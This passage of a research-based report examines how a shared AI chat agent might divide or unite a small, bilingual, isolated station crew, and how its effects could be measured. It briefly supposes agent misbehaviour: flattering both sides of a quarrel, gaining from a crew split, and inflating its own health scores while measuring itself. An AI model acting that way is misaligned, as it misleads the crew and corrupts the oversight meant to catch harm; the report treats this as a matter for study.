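Data from two earlier crews at the same station give some support. *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) reports data from wrist devices that recorded which crew members were near each other in 2015 and 2016. Both crews spent less time together in the second half of the winter. The devices could detect each other 10 to 20 metres apart indoors, so people recorded as near each other were often just in the same part of the building.

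Time spent together also did not reliably show who was good company. After the 2015 winter, the research doctor rated each person on tidiness, humour and whether the doctor would want them on another mission, among other things. People who had closer ties to the crew as a whole tended to get lower ratings. The 2016 ratings did not repeat this pattern, and each year's ratings came from only one person.

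### The clown and the party organisers

Similar crews in the same building can turn out very differently. Johnson, Palinkas and Boster compared three winter crews at the Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station in *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*. Each month, crew members rated how much they interacted with one another. They also said who among them filled informal roles such as clown, peacemaker and social director. In October, after about nine months, one crew was still a single group, another had loose subgroups, and the third had split into three main groups. The split mostly separated scientists from trades workers such as carpenters and plumbers. Many of the scientists were in a "library group" and many of the trades workers were in a "bar group".

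In the crew that stayed together, more than two thirds named the same person as the clown. This person worked in the trades but also spent time with the scientists, and was the main link between the two groups. Three others organised dinners, costume parties, card games and dance lessons, which brought people from both groups together.

The crew that split had started the winter as the most united of the three. Its only social organiser withdrew around midwinter because of harassment, mainly by one crew member. Nobody took over, and morale fell further than in the other two crews. With only three crews, we can't tell whether the organiser's withdrawal caused the split or resulted from it.

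The case for having several such people doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each organiser has a 20% chance of giving up during the winter. A crew with one organiser then has a 20% chance of ending up with none. With three, the chance is 0.2³, or less than 1%, provided that they don't all give up for the same reason. This suggests a risk in letting the agent become the station's only organiser, since a single fault or vote could remove it.

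Johnson and Marc Miller had earlier seen someone hold a group together by being laughed at. At a salmon-fishing camp in Alaska, a strike kept 16 Italian captains idle for half of a four-week season. Johnson and colleagues write that one captain became a court jester for both bunkhouses and even attended his own mock funeral on the tundra. He was the worst fisherman in the camp, had no relatives there and did not mind the jokes. When the strike ended, other captains gave him some of their surplus fish.

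The captain was useful in this role because men had to walk over to the other bunkhouse to join in. An agent might not bring a crew together in the same way, since Ruth's crew could laugh at it in separate French and English chats without ever meeting. But an agent has no standing to lose, and the students who called theirs a cheerleader may have bonded over it.

### A crew that lost a member

Crews can also divide along lines other than nationality. SIRIUS-21 was a simulated Moon mission that ran for eight months from November 2021 in a sealed facility in Moscow. The crew began as three Russians, two Americans and one Emirati. On day 32, one of them broke an arm on an exercise machine and had to leave, and the other five carried on.

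For *A tale of three teams* (2023), Lungeanu, DeChurch and Contractor surveyed the crew twice a week. Before the accident, the crew had two leaders who relied on each other. Afterwards, the same two leaders remained but stopped coordinating. Of the later leadership patterns, 67% had only one leader, 27% had several who did not rely on each other, and 7% had none.

Crew members also answered the survey question, "With whom would you want to go on a 3-year space mission?" At first, they chose one another. From the accident until the end of the mission, two people still chose each other, two chose nobody, and the fifth chose everyone. Both pairs consisted of one Russian and one American, so nationality did not explain the split. The accident may have caused the split, but there is no way to know how the crew would have fared without the accident.

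Lungeanu and colleagues gave the same surveys to two teams of undergraduates who were not isolated and met about once a week. Compared with either student team, members of the isolated crew more often named one another as people who kept them motivated and as people who made tasks difficult. Living together may strengthen both kinds of tie, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of isolation or of the many other differences between a professional crew and undergraduates.

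A divided crew can keep working. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba studied the same five people and found that work and private life blurred together in the second half of the mission, but performance did not drop. So Ruth's station could stay in good repair even if its crew had split into two groups who would rather not speak to each other.

Privacy may ease some of the strain. In HI-SEAS IV, a simulated Mars mission in Hawaii, crew members who felt they had more privacy also tended to report less stress, more happiness and better relations with mission control, according to earlier research that Basner and colleagues cite. An agent could give Malik somewhere private to complain, but it could also reduce his sense of privacy if he suspects that it keeps a record of what he says.

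### Does morale dip in the third quarter?

Many people who work with isolated crews expect the third quarter of a mission to be the worst. Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning named this the third-quarter phenomenon in 1991, after reports from polar missions of low mood, accidents and assaults. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* gives the usual explanation, that past the halfway point the novelty has gone but the end is still far away, and that people recover in the last quarter once they can see "light at the end of the tunnel."

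Most of the evidence is against the third-quarter phenomenon, the theory that mood worsens in the third quarter of a mission, as a general rule. Hawkes and Norris (2017), in *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel*, combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants and found no peak in negative mood in August and September, when the theory predicted one for Antarctic crews. On average, mood was worse at the start of a deployment than at the end.

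Results from space are similar. *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* (Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova, 2021) reviews studies of 30 astronauts and cosmonauts on two space stations, whose mood and social climate did not differ reliably between quarters. Studies of six men who spent 520 days in a simulated Mars mission also found little sign of a third-quarter dip. In an earlier review of 26 reports, half showed no change in negative emotions over time, while some of the rest showed an increase and others a decrease.

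Some findings fit the claim. In a study of astronauts' journals, 14 of 20 people wrote less positively in the third quarter, and 17 did so in the entries the researcher considered closest to morale. If each person's tone were as likely to rise as to fall, 14 or more would decline about 6% of the time, and 17 or more about 0.1% of the time. But a steady decline over the whole mission would produce the same counts, and the researcher judged the changes by eye. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* reports that cosmonauts talking to mission control showed more signs of coping with stress in the third quarter, but calls this only a possible sign of the third-quarter phenomenon.

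Crews have followed different timetables. At the South Pole, morale in the united crew began to recover in August, while in the other two it kept falling until near the end of winter. In SIRIUS-21, complaints about people who made tasks difficult were lowest around the middle of the mission and then rose until the end. The Concordia crew clustered most by nationality in month 9, when, according to the theory, people should have been recovering.

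An Antarctic winter is also a poor place to test the idea, because the harshest weather usually comes in the third quarter and keeps people indoors. Bechtel and Berning themselves warned that people who know how long a mission lasts may produce the dip that researchers expect. For Ruth's crew, the third quarter is roughly July and August. If quarrels increase then, just after a change to the agent's model, she shouldn't assume that either the third quarter or the agent caused them.

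### The third party to a quarrel

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued more than a century ago that a third person changes what can happen between two others. He described several parts that the third can play:

- A **mediator** helps the two settle their quarrel, or decides it for them if both agree to accept the decision.
- A **beneficiary** gains from a quarrel between the others, for example because each of them competes for the third person's support.
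- A **divider** starts or prolongs a quarrel in order to gain power over both.

Simmel wrote about people and groups. What follows applies his ideas to an agent that talks privately with both sides, so it is inference.

Suppose Wen writes to the agent that Oskar never listens. Oskar has already told it that she exaggerates the problem with her instruments. Simmel thought that each side's reasons were easier to accept when a mediator passed them on without the anger. With permission from both, the agent could show Oskar the drift readings and tell Wen how much fuel the laboratory heating uses. But if the agent removes all the anger from Wen's message, Oskar may never learn how badly he has upset her.

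An agent could benefit from a split in the crew without having any motive to. Once the two sides stop talking, each has to ask the agent what the other is planning, so the agent gets more messages. A company that judged its product by use would see a success while relations in the crew were breaking down.

The agent could also divide the crew without planning to, by agreeing with everyone. Models can become more agreeable when they have a stored profile of a user. If the agent has a 70% chance of siding with whoever is asking, and its answers to Wen and Oskar are independent, it has a 49% chance of telling both that they are right. Each would then return to the argument believing that a neutral observer agreed with them. Either might also exaggerate the agent's support, as some people did with the voice agent Lisa.

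Keeping private conversations separate, as Claude Tag does, protects Wen's confidences but doesn't stop the agent from telling her and Oskar contradictory things. The separation may even make the contradiction harder to catch, because the agent can't compare the two conversations. It might help more if, when someone complains about an absent colleague, the agent declined to say who is right and offered to help the person raise the matter with that colleague directly.

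### Friends, enemies and a seventh party

The psychologist Fritz Heider developed balance theory in the 1940s to explain why some combinations of likes and dislikes feel uncomfortable. If Hana likes both Oskar and Wen, but they dislike each other, she can ease the discomfort by trying to reconcile them or by drifting away from one of them.

Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later turned this into mathematics. Write $s_{AB} = +1$ if A and B are on good terms and $-1$ if they are on bad terms. A triangle of three people is balanced when

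$$s_{AB} \times s_{BC} \times s_{AC} = +1$$

A triangle of three friends is balanced, and so is a triangle of two friends with a common enemy. Hana's triangle is unbalanced because two positive ties and one negative tie multiply to −1. If every pair in a group has a positive or negative tie, all the triangles are balanced only when everyone is on good terms or the group has split into two camps that are friendly inside and hostile to each other.

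Suppose that the station has split completely by language, and that all six people are still on good terms with the agent. Each of the 15 pairs of people forms a triangle with it. The six pairs within a camp make balanced triangles, and the nine pairs between camps make unbalanced ones. The crew could restore balance if all nine of those pairs made peace, or if the three members of one camp turned against the agent. The first takes nine changes and the second takes three. By that count, the agent could more easily end up on one side than reconcile the two. If it already serves English speakers better, it will probably end up on their side.

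The theory doesn't say that people take the route with the fewest changes. Two people who dislike each other can comfortably share a coffee machine, so the triangles matter only if the crew starts to think of the agent as someone who takes sides.

Real crews also don't have to split into two camps of friends. In SIRIUS-21, the two people who wanted no one from the crew on a future mission did not choose each other either. This doesn't disprove the theory, because not choosing someone for a three-year mission doesn't mean hating them, but it does suggest that a crew can fragment without forming camps.

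### What crews and laboratories have tried

CIMON, a floating, talking AI assistant based on IBM's Watson software, went to the International Space Station in 2018. *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson) describes it as able to hold basic conversations and help with experiments, but dependent on a connection to Earth. Its successor could also recognize faces and emotional tone. *Deep space missions will test astronauts' mental health. Could AI companions help?* (Loeffler, 2023) calls the results mixed and compares CIMON to a floating smart speaker.

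Bensch and colleagues interviewed three astronauts and 12 spaceflight experts about what an AI assistant for astronauts should do. The interviewees mostly discussed reliability, working without a connection to Earth, and adapting to the user. One engineer said that some people would love a joke every five minutes while others would want "military-style instructions". A private assistant can satisfy both, but an agent shared in one chat has to choose one style or treat people differently in front of each other.

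A language model has also been tested with a crew in a simulated Mars habitat. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) gave a voice assistant called Harmony to seven people who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. Harmony ran on GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than today's models. In one session before the mission and three during it, participants asked about set situations, such as a dislocated shoulder or a failed water supply, and then rated the experience. Over time, they found Harmony more stimulating but less useful and less adaptable.

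Two of the set situations were about relations between people. Participants asked for a game to strengthen the team in one, and for help communicating with a foreign colleague in the other. Hilgers and colleagues measured how good the answers seemed and how long people took to ask, but not whether the crew got on better. Published accounts of CIMON focus on whether the technology worked. NASA's Alexandra Whitmire told Loeffler that an AI companion might give some astronauts "a safe sounding board" but that it could not replace the crew's cohesion.

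Laboratory experiments have studied how robots affect relations between people, but only among strangers and for short periods. In 2015, Malte Jung, Nikolas Martelaro and Pamela Hinds had a robot object when an actor posing as a team member made a personal attack during a shared task. They expected the objection to repair the damage, but it made people more aware of the conflict, which they might otherwise have ignored. Whether that helps probably depends on how long the group has to live together. People who part in an hour can let an insult go, but at the station an insult that nobody mentions may still matter months later.

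Hadas Erel and colleagues (2021) had one person play a ball game with two robots. People the robots mostly left out felt less of a sense of belonging, even though they knew they were playing with machines. Because each game included only one person, the experiment couldn't show how exclusion affects relationships between people. The closest evidence is the Tetris experiment, in which players who got few turns felt more distant from their partners.

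### Two languages and one agent

At Ruth's station, the split could deepen without anybody noticing the agent's part in it. When Malik asks in French how to recalibrate a sensor, the agent writes three lines, but when Oskar asks in English about a fuel pump, it writes a page. Malik and Wen start asking each other instead, and Pieter, who never wrote to it much, stops altogether. The agent's notes fill up with the English speakers' plans, so its reminders and summaries are increasingly about those plans. By July, the French speakers call it "Oskar's agent", and when it reminds everyone to log their fuel, they take the reminder as coming from Oskar.

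Good translation could separate the groups too. If the agent translates every message instantly, nobody has to struggle through a conversation in the other language, and Malik's English stops improving. The two groups might message each other often, but nearly all of that contact would pass through the agent. If the agent then failed in September, the groups would be worse at talking to each other than they had been in March.

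The first fix is to make the agent serve everyone equally. To test it, the office at home could ask it the same questions in both languages, then correct its instructions. Summaries could go out in French and English at the same time, so no one has to ask a colleague what the others decided. These changes would remove a grievance, but they wouldn't give Hana a reason to sit next to Malik.

The South Pole crews suggest a more ambitious use of the agent, which is to create occasions for people to meet. It could propose that Hana and Malik count the medical stores together, or remind Pieter that Oskar once offered to teach everyone cards. It would have to ask different people to organise things each time, so that the crew had several organisers and didn't depend on the agent. However, people at Concordia reported more conflict in the rounds when they had more contact, and forcing two people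 who have just quarrelled to work together could make things worse.

The agent could also help Wen and Oskar separately to prepare for a conversation about the heating, and then stay out of it. Wen could practise explaining the technical part in English, and Oskar could learn enough about the instruments to ask a sensible question. The agent would not tell either of them that the other was wrong. They might still disagree, since the fuel and the instruments are real problems, but the other four would be less likely to feel they had to take sides.

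## How to measure the agent's influence

By August, Ruth suspects that the agent has helped to divide her crew. She could mean that it treats the six of them differently, that the group is changing, or that the agent is causing the change. She needs to check each claim separately, because the crew could be dividing over the heating even if the agent is even-handed, and a biased agent could do little harm if nobody cares what it says. She needs the agent's own records to check how it treats people. She needs months of data on the crew to see whether the group is changing. To tell whether the agent is causing the change, she also needs some idea of how the crew would have fared without it.

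### Auditing the agent's replies

Suppose the agent sent 100 replies in a week: 5 to Pieter, 5 to Malik, 10 to Wen, 10 to Hana, 20 to Ruth and 50 to Oskar. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe unequal incomes, reduces such a list to one number. With the $n$ members in order from fewest replies to most, and $x_i$ replies going to the member in place $i$, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n\sum_i x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

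Here the first sum is 1×5 + 2×5 + 3×10 + 4×10 + 5×20 + 6×50 = 485, so $G$ = 970/600 − 7/6 = 0.45. Equal shares would give 0. In a group of six, the score would be 0.83 rather than 1 if one person got every reply, so researchers who study small groups often multiply by $n/(n-1)$, which turns 0.45 into 0.54. An agent that picked each reply's recipient by rolling a die would score about 0.12 on average, so a low score above zero means little.

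A score of 0.45 shows that the replies were unequal, but not that the agent was unfair. If Oskar wrote half the requests, the agent may have just answered everybody. Totals can also hide neglect. *Collective intelligence in teams* warns that equality of speaking time is almost never constant, and the same is true of an agent's replies. An agent that helped only one person each week, and a different person each time, would score 0 after six weeks, even though five people got no help each week.

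A fairer audit compares how often people get a full answer when they ask. Say Oskar got one for 96 of his 120 requests (80%) and Malik for 36 of his 60 (60%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{120} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{60}} \approx 0.073$$

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 6 to 34 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone would be a poor explanation.

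But this calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which is seldom true. When Malik asks five questions about one broken sensor, a misunderstanding in the first answer can make the other four wrong too. If requests come in conversations of five, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 requests provide only as much information as 60 independent ones. The interval then runs from about −5 to 45 points, which includes zero, so the agent might be treating the two men alike.

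They may also ask for different things. Suppose the agent fully answers 90% of factual questions and 30% of requests to diagnose a fault, whoever asks:

| | Factual questions | Fault diagnosis | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskar | 90 of 100 | 6 of 20 | 96 of 120 |
| Malik | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 36 of 60 |

The whole 20-point gap now comes from the mix of requests. But sorting requests by type can also hide a real problem. If Malik stopped asking factual questions because the agent answered them badly in March, then poor service changed his mix of requests.

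The office at home could test whether the agent's answers depend on who is asking or on how the request is worded. It would send a copy of the agent the same request under different names, then change the wording while keeping the name. Raters would judge the answers without knowing which name was on the request. The copy needs the station agent's notes, since a difference in treatment may come from them. The test messages must stay out of the real agent's memory.

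### Following the crew's ties

Boschi and Wit (2026), in *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling*, distinguish relational states, such as a friendship, which last for a time, from relational events, such as a message, which happen at one moment. Surveys record states, and message logs record events. Surveys in April and July can show that Hana no longer goes to Wen for advice, but not whether she stopped before or after their quarrel in May.

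Stochastic actor-oriented models try to fill in what happened between surveys. Koskinen and Snijders (2022), in *Multilevel Longitudinal Analysis of Social Networks*, describe a process in which people get occasional opportunities to add or drop one tie, or to leave everything as it is. The chance that person $i$ chooses outcome $y'$ is

$$p_i(y') = \frac{\exp f_i(y')}{\sum_{\tilde y} \exp f_i(\tilde y)}$$

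where $f_i$ scores how attractive each outcome is to that person, and the sum covers all the outcomes open to them. Suppose Hana can change any of her five possible advice ties or do nothing. Five of these six options score 0. Starting to ask Malik scores 1, because he already asks her. She then has a 35% chance of choosing Malik and a 13% chance of choosing each other option. The researcher works backwards from the surveys to estimate how much such things as returning a favour must have counted.

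These models can also help separate influence from selection. Koskinen and Snijders studied whether Dutch teenagers picked up petty crime from their friends or chose friends who already committed the same crimes. At the station, Malik might start relying on the agent because Wen does, or he might grow closer to Wen because they both rely on it. The models show which change tends to follow the other, but Koskinen and Snijders point out that this doesn't prove cause.

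Six people are too few for most of this. An earlier study analysed the Dutch classes one at a time and could use only 21 of the 126, because most were too small for such a complicated model. Koskinen and Snijders were able to use 81 by estimating them together. A crew of six has 30 possible advice ties, counting each direction separately, and perhaps four or five change between two surveys. According to *Statistical Power in Longitudinal Network Studies* (2017), a study gains power from more people, more networks and more rounds of data. Ruth has only one crew, but she can add more rounds of data.

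A message log gives far more data. Relational event models use it to estimate, as *A Relational Event Approach to Modeling Behavioral Dynamics* (2017) puts it, "what drives what happens next". The rate at which sender $s$ writes to receiver $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_{sr}(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,\exp\big(\theta_1 x_{1}(t) + \theta_2 x_{2}(t) + \dots\big)$$

Each $x$ describes the pair's situation at that moment, such as how often $r$ has written to $s$ before, and each $\theta$ is the strength of its effect. Six people and an agent make 42 sender-receiver pairs. For each message, the researcher can randomly pick another pair who could have exchanged one at that moment but didn't, and look for what distinguishes the two pairs. If one $x$ is 1 whenever the agent has mentioned the receiver in the past hour, and its $\theta$ is 0.7, people write to someone about twice as often in the hour after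 the agent mentions them ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$).

That would be worth knowing about Malik, but the agent and his colleagues may both have been reacting to a good idea of his. The model also starts with a count of zero past messages for every pair, which Boschi and Wit warn is wrong if people already knew each other, so the crew should begin logging on the day it first meets. A message to the whole chat has five human receivers and needs an extended version of the model. Ten thousand messages from Ruth's station would describe her crew precisely, but they would be evidence about only one crew. *Gender, status, and team interaction* applied relational event models to wearable-sensor data from 11 research groups, which gives some protection against mistaking one group's habits for a rule.

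### Scoring whether people feel included

Counting messages doesn't show whether anyone took Malik seriously. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (Choi and Nixon, 2026) proposes "inclusion analytics", which scores a chat on who gets to speak, whether people treat each other with respect, and whose ideas the group takes up. Like Group Communication Analysis, it needs no hand-labelled messages. Choi and Nixon tried it on conversations they had a language model write, in which a third speaker said little, was rude or had every idea ignored. They also tried it on 74 real teams, apparently the ones from the 20-minute moon-survival experiment.

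The measure of how unequally members spoke worked best. It is a rescaled Gini coefficient, and it averaged 0.09 in the balanced artificial chats and 0.45 in the unbalanced ones. Anyone who reuses it should double the printed formula, which can't rise above 0.5 although some of the reported scores do. In the real teams, the result depended on whether Choi and Nixon counted messages or words. Teams with an AI scored 0.20 by number of messages and all-human teams scored 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance. By number of words, teams with an AI were much less equal, scoring 0.64 against 0.39 for all-human teams. Both scores count the AI as a member, so neither shows whether the two students in a team shared the remaining talk equally.

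For respect, the method checks whether other people echo someone's polite phrases in the next few messages. A person who never says anything polite gets no score, because there is nothing to echo. The rude speaker in the artificial chats therefore had no score, and the results showed only lower scores for the other two speakers.

The measure of whose ideas the group took up could not identify the speaker everyone ignored, which is what the crew would most need it to do. It looks for later messages with a similar meaning, so it can count a dismissal as uptake, as Group Communication Analysis can. It also counts phrases of agreement, so a habitual "yeah" raised the score of an idea that nobody used. Choi and Nixon present all this as a first step. Until a better measure exists, someone could spend about an hour a month marking which of twenty suggestions the crew acted on.

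### When people take the sensors off

Much of what a crew does never appears in the chat, so researchers have tried wearable sensors. But people choose whether to wear them, and that choice can depend on what the researcher wants to measure. At Concordia, the sensors people wore recorded no contact on 40% of days, compared with about 10% for sensors fixed to the walls of rooms. Cantisani and colleagues took this gap to suggest that equipment faults alone did not explain the days without recorded contact. Participants could pause at any time by taking out the battery.

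Suppose Malik wears his sensor on 8 days out of 14 and spends three hours a day near other people. On the other six days he stays in his room and sees people for half an hour. His true average is 1.9 hours a day. Leaving out the missing days gives 3.0 hours, and counting them as zero gives 1.7. Zero is the better guess here, but leaving the days out would be right if they had been ordinary days when his sensor's battery was flat, and the data would look the same in both cases.

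Cantisani and colleagues suggest that taking a sensor off might be a sign of strain, and that researchers should study this. But a station that treated removal as an alarm would penalise people for using a right it had given them.

Equipment can also cause problems. In the dry air at Concordia, plastic covers built up static electricity, so the researchers put the sensors in paper envelopes. In the two earlier winters that Basner and colleagues studied, 4 of 25 people wore their wrist devices too little for the researchers to use their data. Signal strength was too unreliable to show how close two people were. The first year's devices could either send or receive but not both at once, so the crew seemed to spend 62% of its time alone, compared with 52% the next year. Basner and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, because the second crew's devices had more chances to detect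 each other. The manufacturer has since dropped the feature.

If Wen moves her conversations to a private chat channel, a program that reads only the main channel will record her as withdrawn.

### Warnings before a crew splits

Steve Kozlowski, a psychologist at Michigan State University, has followed simulated space missions since 2009. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Teams in Space*, he describes three missions of more than six months, each with a crew of six. In all three, one or more members began to fall out of step with the rest between the fourth and seventh months, and the crew split into two or three clusters. No single dramatic moment marked the change, but daily journals and wearable badges helped the researchers see it.

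For a crew whose winter starts in February, those months are roughly May to September. If Ruth's crew splits in July, it will have split at about the same stage as three crews that had no shared agent, though three crews are too few to establish a timetable.

Noshir Contractor and Leslie DeChurch of Northwestern University want to forecast trouble among crewmates. Contractor told GeekWire in 2019 that the warning signs lie more in the pattern of communication than in its content. Healthy signs are that crewmates answer each other quickly and talk as equals rather than through a chain of command. A program could track both without reading the messages, which would make it less intrusive than one that looks for angry messages.

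*Houston, We Have a Solution* (Kellogg Insight, 2025) describes research on a dozen simulated missions between 2016 and 2020. As a mission went on, crews got better at the tasks they had trained for but worse at creative thinking and at understanding unfamiliar problems. A station that measured only routine work would therefore miss the decline. The best predictor of high performance was a balance between finding crewmates easy to work with and being held to account by them, so a dashboard that treated every complaint as a bad sign would be misleading.

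Contractor and DeChurch have built their findings into a dashboard, TEAMSTaR, which shows a crew how its relations might develop and what could change them. Kellogg Insight calls the early tests promising but gives no error rates, which matter because even a low rate can produce several false warnings over many checks. If a program checks all 15 pairs in a six-person crew each week for 39 weeks, it makes 585 checks, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about six false warnings of quarrels.

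Acting on a warning also makes it hard to check whether the warning was right. Suppose the dashboard predicts that Wen and Oskar will clash in week 16, and Ruth follows Contractor's suggestion and gives them a job they both do well. If they get on, either the job helped or the forecast was wrong. To tell which, researchers would have to record some forecasts without showing them to anyone, which is hard to justify if the predicted trouble is serious.

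### Would it have happened anyway?

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for research that treats an AI model as an intervention and follows its effects on people over long periods. They compare three methods. Randomised trials can isolate a cause, but people drop out, or behave differently because they know they are being recorded. Field studies capture ordinary use, but can't rule out other causes, and companies hold most of the data. Simulated users make it safe to test dangerous situations, but their behaviour becomes unrealistic over long periods. The trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and involved individuals talking to a chatbot, not groups sharing one.

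A crew could measure itself for a few weeks before the agent arrives, but other things will change after that too. The sun sets for the winter, the fresh food runs out, and people get to know each other's habits. If the crew's cohesion falls from 4.2 to 3.5 on a five-point scale between March and June, someone who compares only the before and after scores would attribute the whole 0.7-point drop to the agent.

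Introducing agents at different times in different stations gives a better comparison. Suppose cohesion falls by 0.7 points at stations with an agent, and from 4.1 to 3.7 over the same months at stations still waiting for one. The estimated effect of the agent is then a loss of 0.3 points, if both sets of stations would have changed by the same amount without it. The order should be random, because a station that volunteers early may have a keener leader or a more troubled crew.

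The number of stations limits what such a study can show, however many people or messages it includes. If three of six stations are chosen at random to get agents, there are 20 possible choices. Even if all three stations with agents end up worse than the three without, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the agents had no effect. With eight stations, four of them with agents, it would happen by chance one time in 70, so the same result would be much more convincing.

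Stations waiting for an agent can serve as a comparison only until they get one. If they all get one in July, nobody can measure the effect of having an agent for nine months. To measure that, some crews would have to go the whole winter without one.

### Why silent weeks can miss the main effect

Ruth has only one station, so she might prefer to silence the agent in randomly chosen weeks and compare those with the rest. This would work well for effects that appear and disappear quickly, such as the number of messages people send, but badly for carry-over from one week to the next, the effect a crew has most reason to worry about.

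Suppose the agent adds one point of division to the crew in each week that it is active, and 80% of whatever has built up remains a week later:

$$D_t = 0.8\,D_{t-1} + A_t$$

$D_t$ is the division in week $t$ that comes from the agent, and $A_t$ is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is silent. A crew whose agent is always active approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. A crew without one stays at 0, so the full effect is 5. This is what different designs would find on average, once the early weeks have passed:

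| Comparison | Effect it finds |
|---|---|
| Crews always with an agent and crews never with one | 5.0 |
| Active and silent weeks in strict alternation | 0.6 |
| Active and silent weeks in random order | 1.0 |
| Last weeks of alternating four-week blocks | 2.1 |

Most of the division in the crew carries over into weeks when the agent is silent, so those weeks look nearly as bad as the active ones. Comparing the two therefore misses a larger share of an effect the longer it lasts. If an agent permanently split the crew in its first week, this comparison would make it seem harmless for the rest of the winter.

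Researchers often deal with carry-over by leaving a gap for the old effect to fade. In this example, the effect takes more than ten weeks to fade by 90%, and the winter has room for perhaps two such gaps. Randomizing the order of active and silent weeks partly helps, because Ruth can compare silent weeks that follow an active week with silent weeks that follow another silent one. A difference between them suggests carry-over, but in 26 weeks she would have only about six or seven of each.

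To test carry-over directly, researchers can turn the agent off for good and keep measuring. This could show whether the crew's opinions stay where they are or drift back, which is where the two models of changing opinions differ most. But losing the agent can itself affect the crew. People have to find the stock lists without it, and some may be annoyed. If it happens in October, they are also looking forward to the plane. A second crew that keeps its agent until November would help separate these effects.

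What "off" means also matters. An agent may stop posting but still answer questions, or stop both and still read the chat. Silencing only its unprompted posts tests whether those posts have an effect, but any influence from its answers, notes and presence remains. For safety reasons, a station could hardly switch off more than the unprompted posts for most of the winter.

### When the agent itself changes

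Commercial agents change within a few months, but all these designs assume that the agent in June is the same as the agent in March. In August 2026, two months after launching Claude Tag, Anthropic changed how the agent decides when to speak. If Ruth had begun measuring at the launch, her data would cover two different agents, and a jump in the number of posts after the change wouldn't be evidence that her crew had changed.

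Freezing the version for the winter is the simplest solution if the supplier allows it, but the crew would then miss fixes for known faults. Otherwise, the office at home could ask a copy of the agent the same thirty questions every week. If its answers suddenly become shorter or more agreeable, the agent has changed. If they stay the same while the crew's conversations with it change, the cause is more likely to be the crew or the notes the agent has gathered from them. Testing one copy with the current notes and another with the notes from February would help distinguish between those two causes.

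If several stations receive the same update in different weeks, in random order, each update becomes a small experiment. A supplier could arrange this more easily than any outside researcher.

### Who should do the measuring

The agent itself is the obvious candidate to do the measuring, since it already reads everything. *Towards Intelligent Psycho-Social Support to Augment Behavioral Health Management in Isolated Environments*, Nguyen's 2025 doctoral thesis, sets out what an automated support system for isolated people would have to do, including both assessing and helping them. Space crews have good reason to want such a system, because a message to Mars and back can take most of an hour.

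A shared agent that both measures a group and tries to influence it has a conflict of interest. Suppose it judges the crew's health by how fast people answer each other, and also reminds them to answer. Replies speed up and the score improves, even though Wen and Oskar like each other no better. The agent would also be collecting the evidence about whether it harms the group. If it asks Malik how he feels about it, he may give a polite answer, or worry that the agent will record a frank one.

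The agent may not be a very good judge of people. In Nguyen's tests on the journals of people in a simulated space habitat, newer language-processing methods detected negative moods better than older ones, but looking words up in a list did about as well overall. According to Mitchell and colleagues, language models also reason poorly about elapsed time. This matters because one gloomy remark a week for ten weeks may mean something worse than ten in one evening, which may just reflect a bad day.

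Another answer is that the crew should look after itself. Wildman, Fedele and colleagues (2023), in *Team Self-Maintenance during Long-Duration Space Exploration*, define team self-maintenance as monitoring, adjusting and maintaining a team's psychological well-being without outside support. In their framework, teams do this by sharing information, regulating themselves, recovering resources and giving emotional support. The framework makes well-being a goal alongside performance, and it covers boredom as well as conflict, since long periods of routine can wear a crew down. They built it from earlier research and interviews with nine experts. It still has to be tested, and they expect it to apply mainly to long space missions.

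Contractor reached a similar view from trials of the dashboard, telling Kellogg Insight that it works much better for self-regulation than "as something to be imposed on a crew by outside observers". But a crew can fail to notice its own decline, and whoever runs the measurements may be part of the problem. If Ruth holds the results, Malik will hesitate to report that nobody listens to him.

Being measured can feel like surveillance no matter who does the measuring, and some of the Google teams felt this way about Team Agent. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* notes that astronauts are reluctant to have their emotions monitored, and suggests adding measures that are harder for them to control, such as eye tracking and analysis of facial expressions. These might give more accurate data, but people who dislike being watched will probably mind at least as much when they can't control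 what they reveal.

Anonymity offers little protection among six people. If the crew's average falls from 4.0 to 3.5, a single person may have gone from 5 to 2, and the others will probably guess who. Basner and colleagues did not analyse their results by job, partly because readers could then have identified individuals. They also saw it as an advantage that their devices were too crude to record what anyone said.

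### A schedule for the station (a proposal)

The schedule below is an untested proposal. It fits within the time that people at Concordia could spare, which was about 15 minutes a week per person for each research project.

| When | What happens | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last plane | The crew agrees on the rules, uses the chat for two weeks without the agent and fills in the first survey | 30 minutes |
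| Every week | Four questions on paper: did people listen to you, did you hold anything back, how close do you feel to the crew, and did the agent help or get in the way? | 3 minutes |
| Every week | A separate program counts messages, reply times and the agent's replies to each member, and the office runs its thirty test questions | None |
| Every month | Each person names those they went to for advice and one suggestion that the crew ignored | 7 minutes |
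| Every month | The crew discusses one or two specific events together | 15 minutes |
| April to July | The agent makes no unprompted posts, apart from safety alerts, in 8 weeks drawn at random from 16 | None |
| October to November | The agent makes no unprompted posts apart from safety alerts, and the surveys continue | None |

The monthly discussion is included because it may help the crew. *Teams in Space* describes an analysis of 31 studies in which teams that held such debriefs performed about 20 to 25% better than teams that didn't. Debriefs worked best with a clear structure and an outside facilitator, and participants should look for lessons rather than someone to blame. The station has no outsider, so the six could take turns facilitating. The discussions might also change the crew, so they should run the same way whether the agent is posting or silent.

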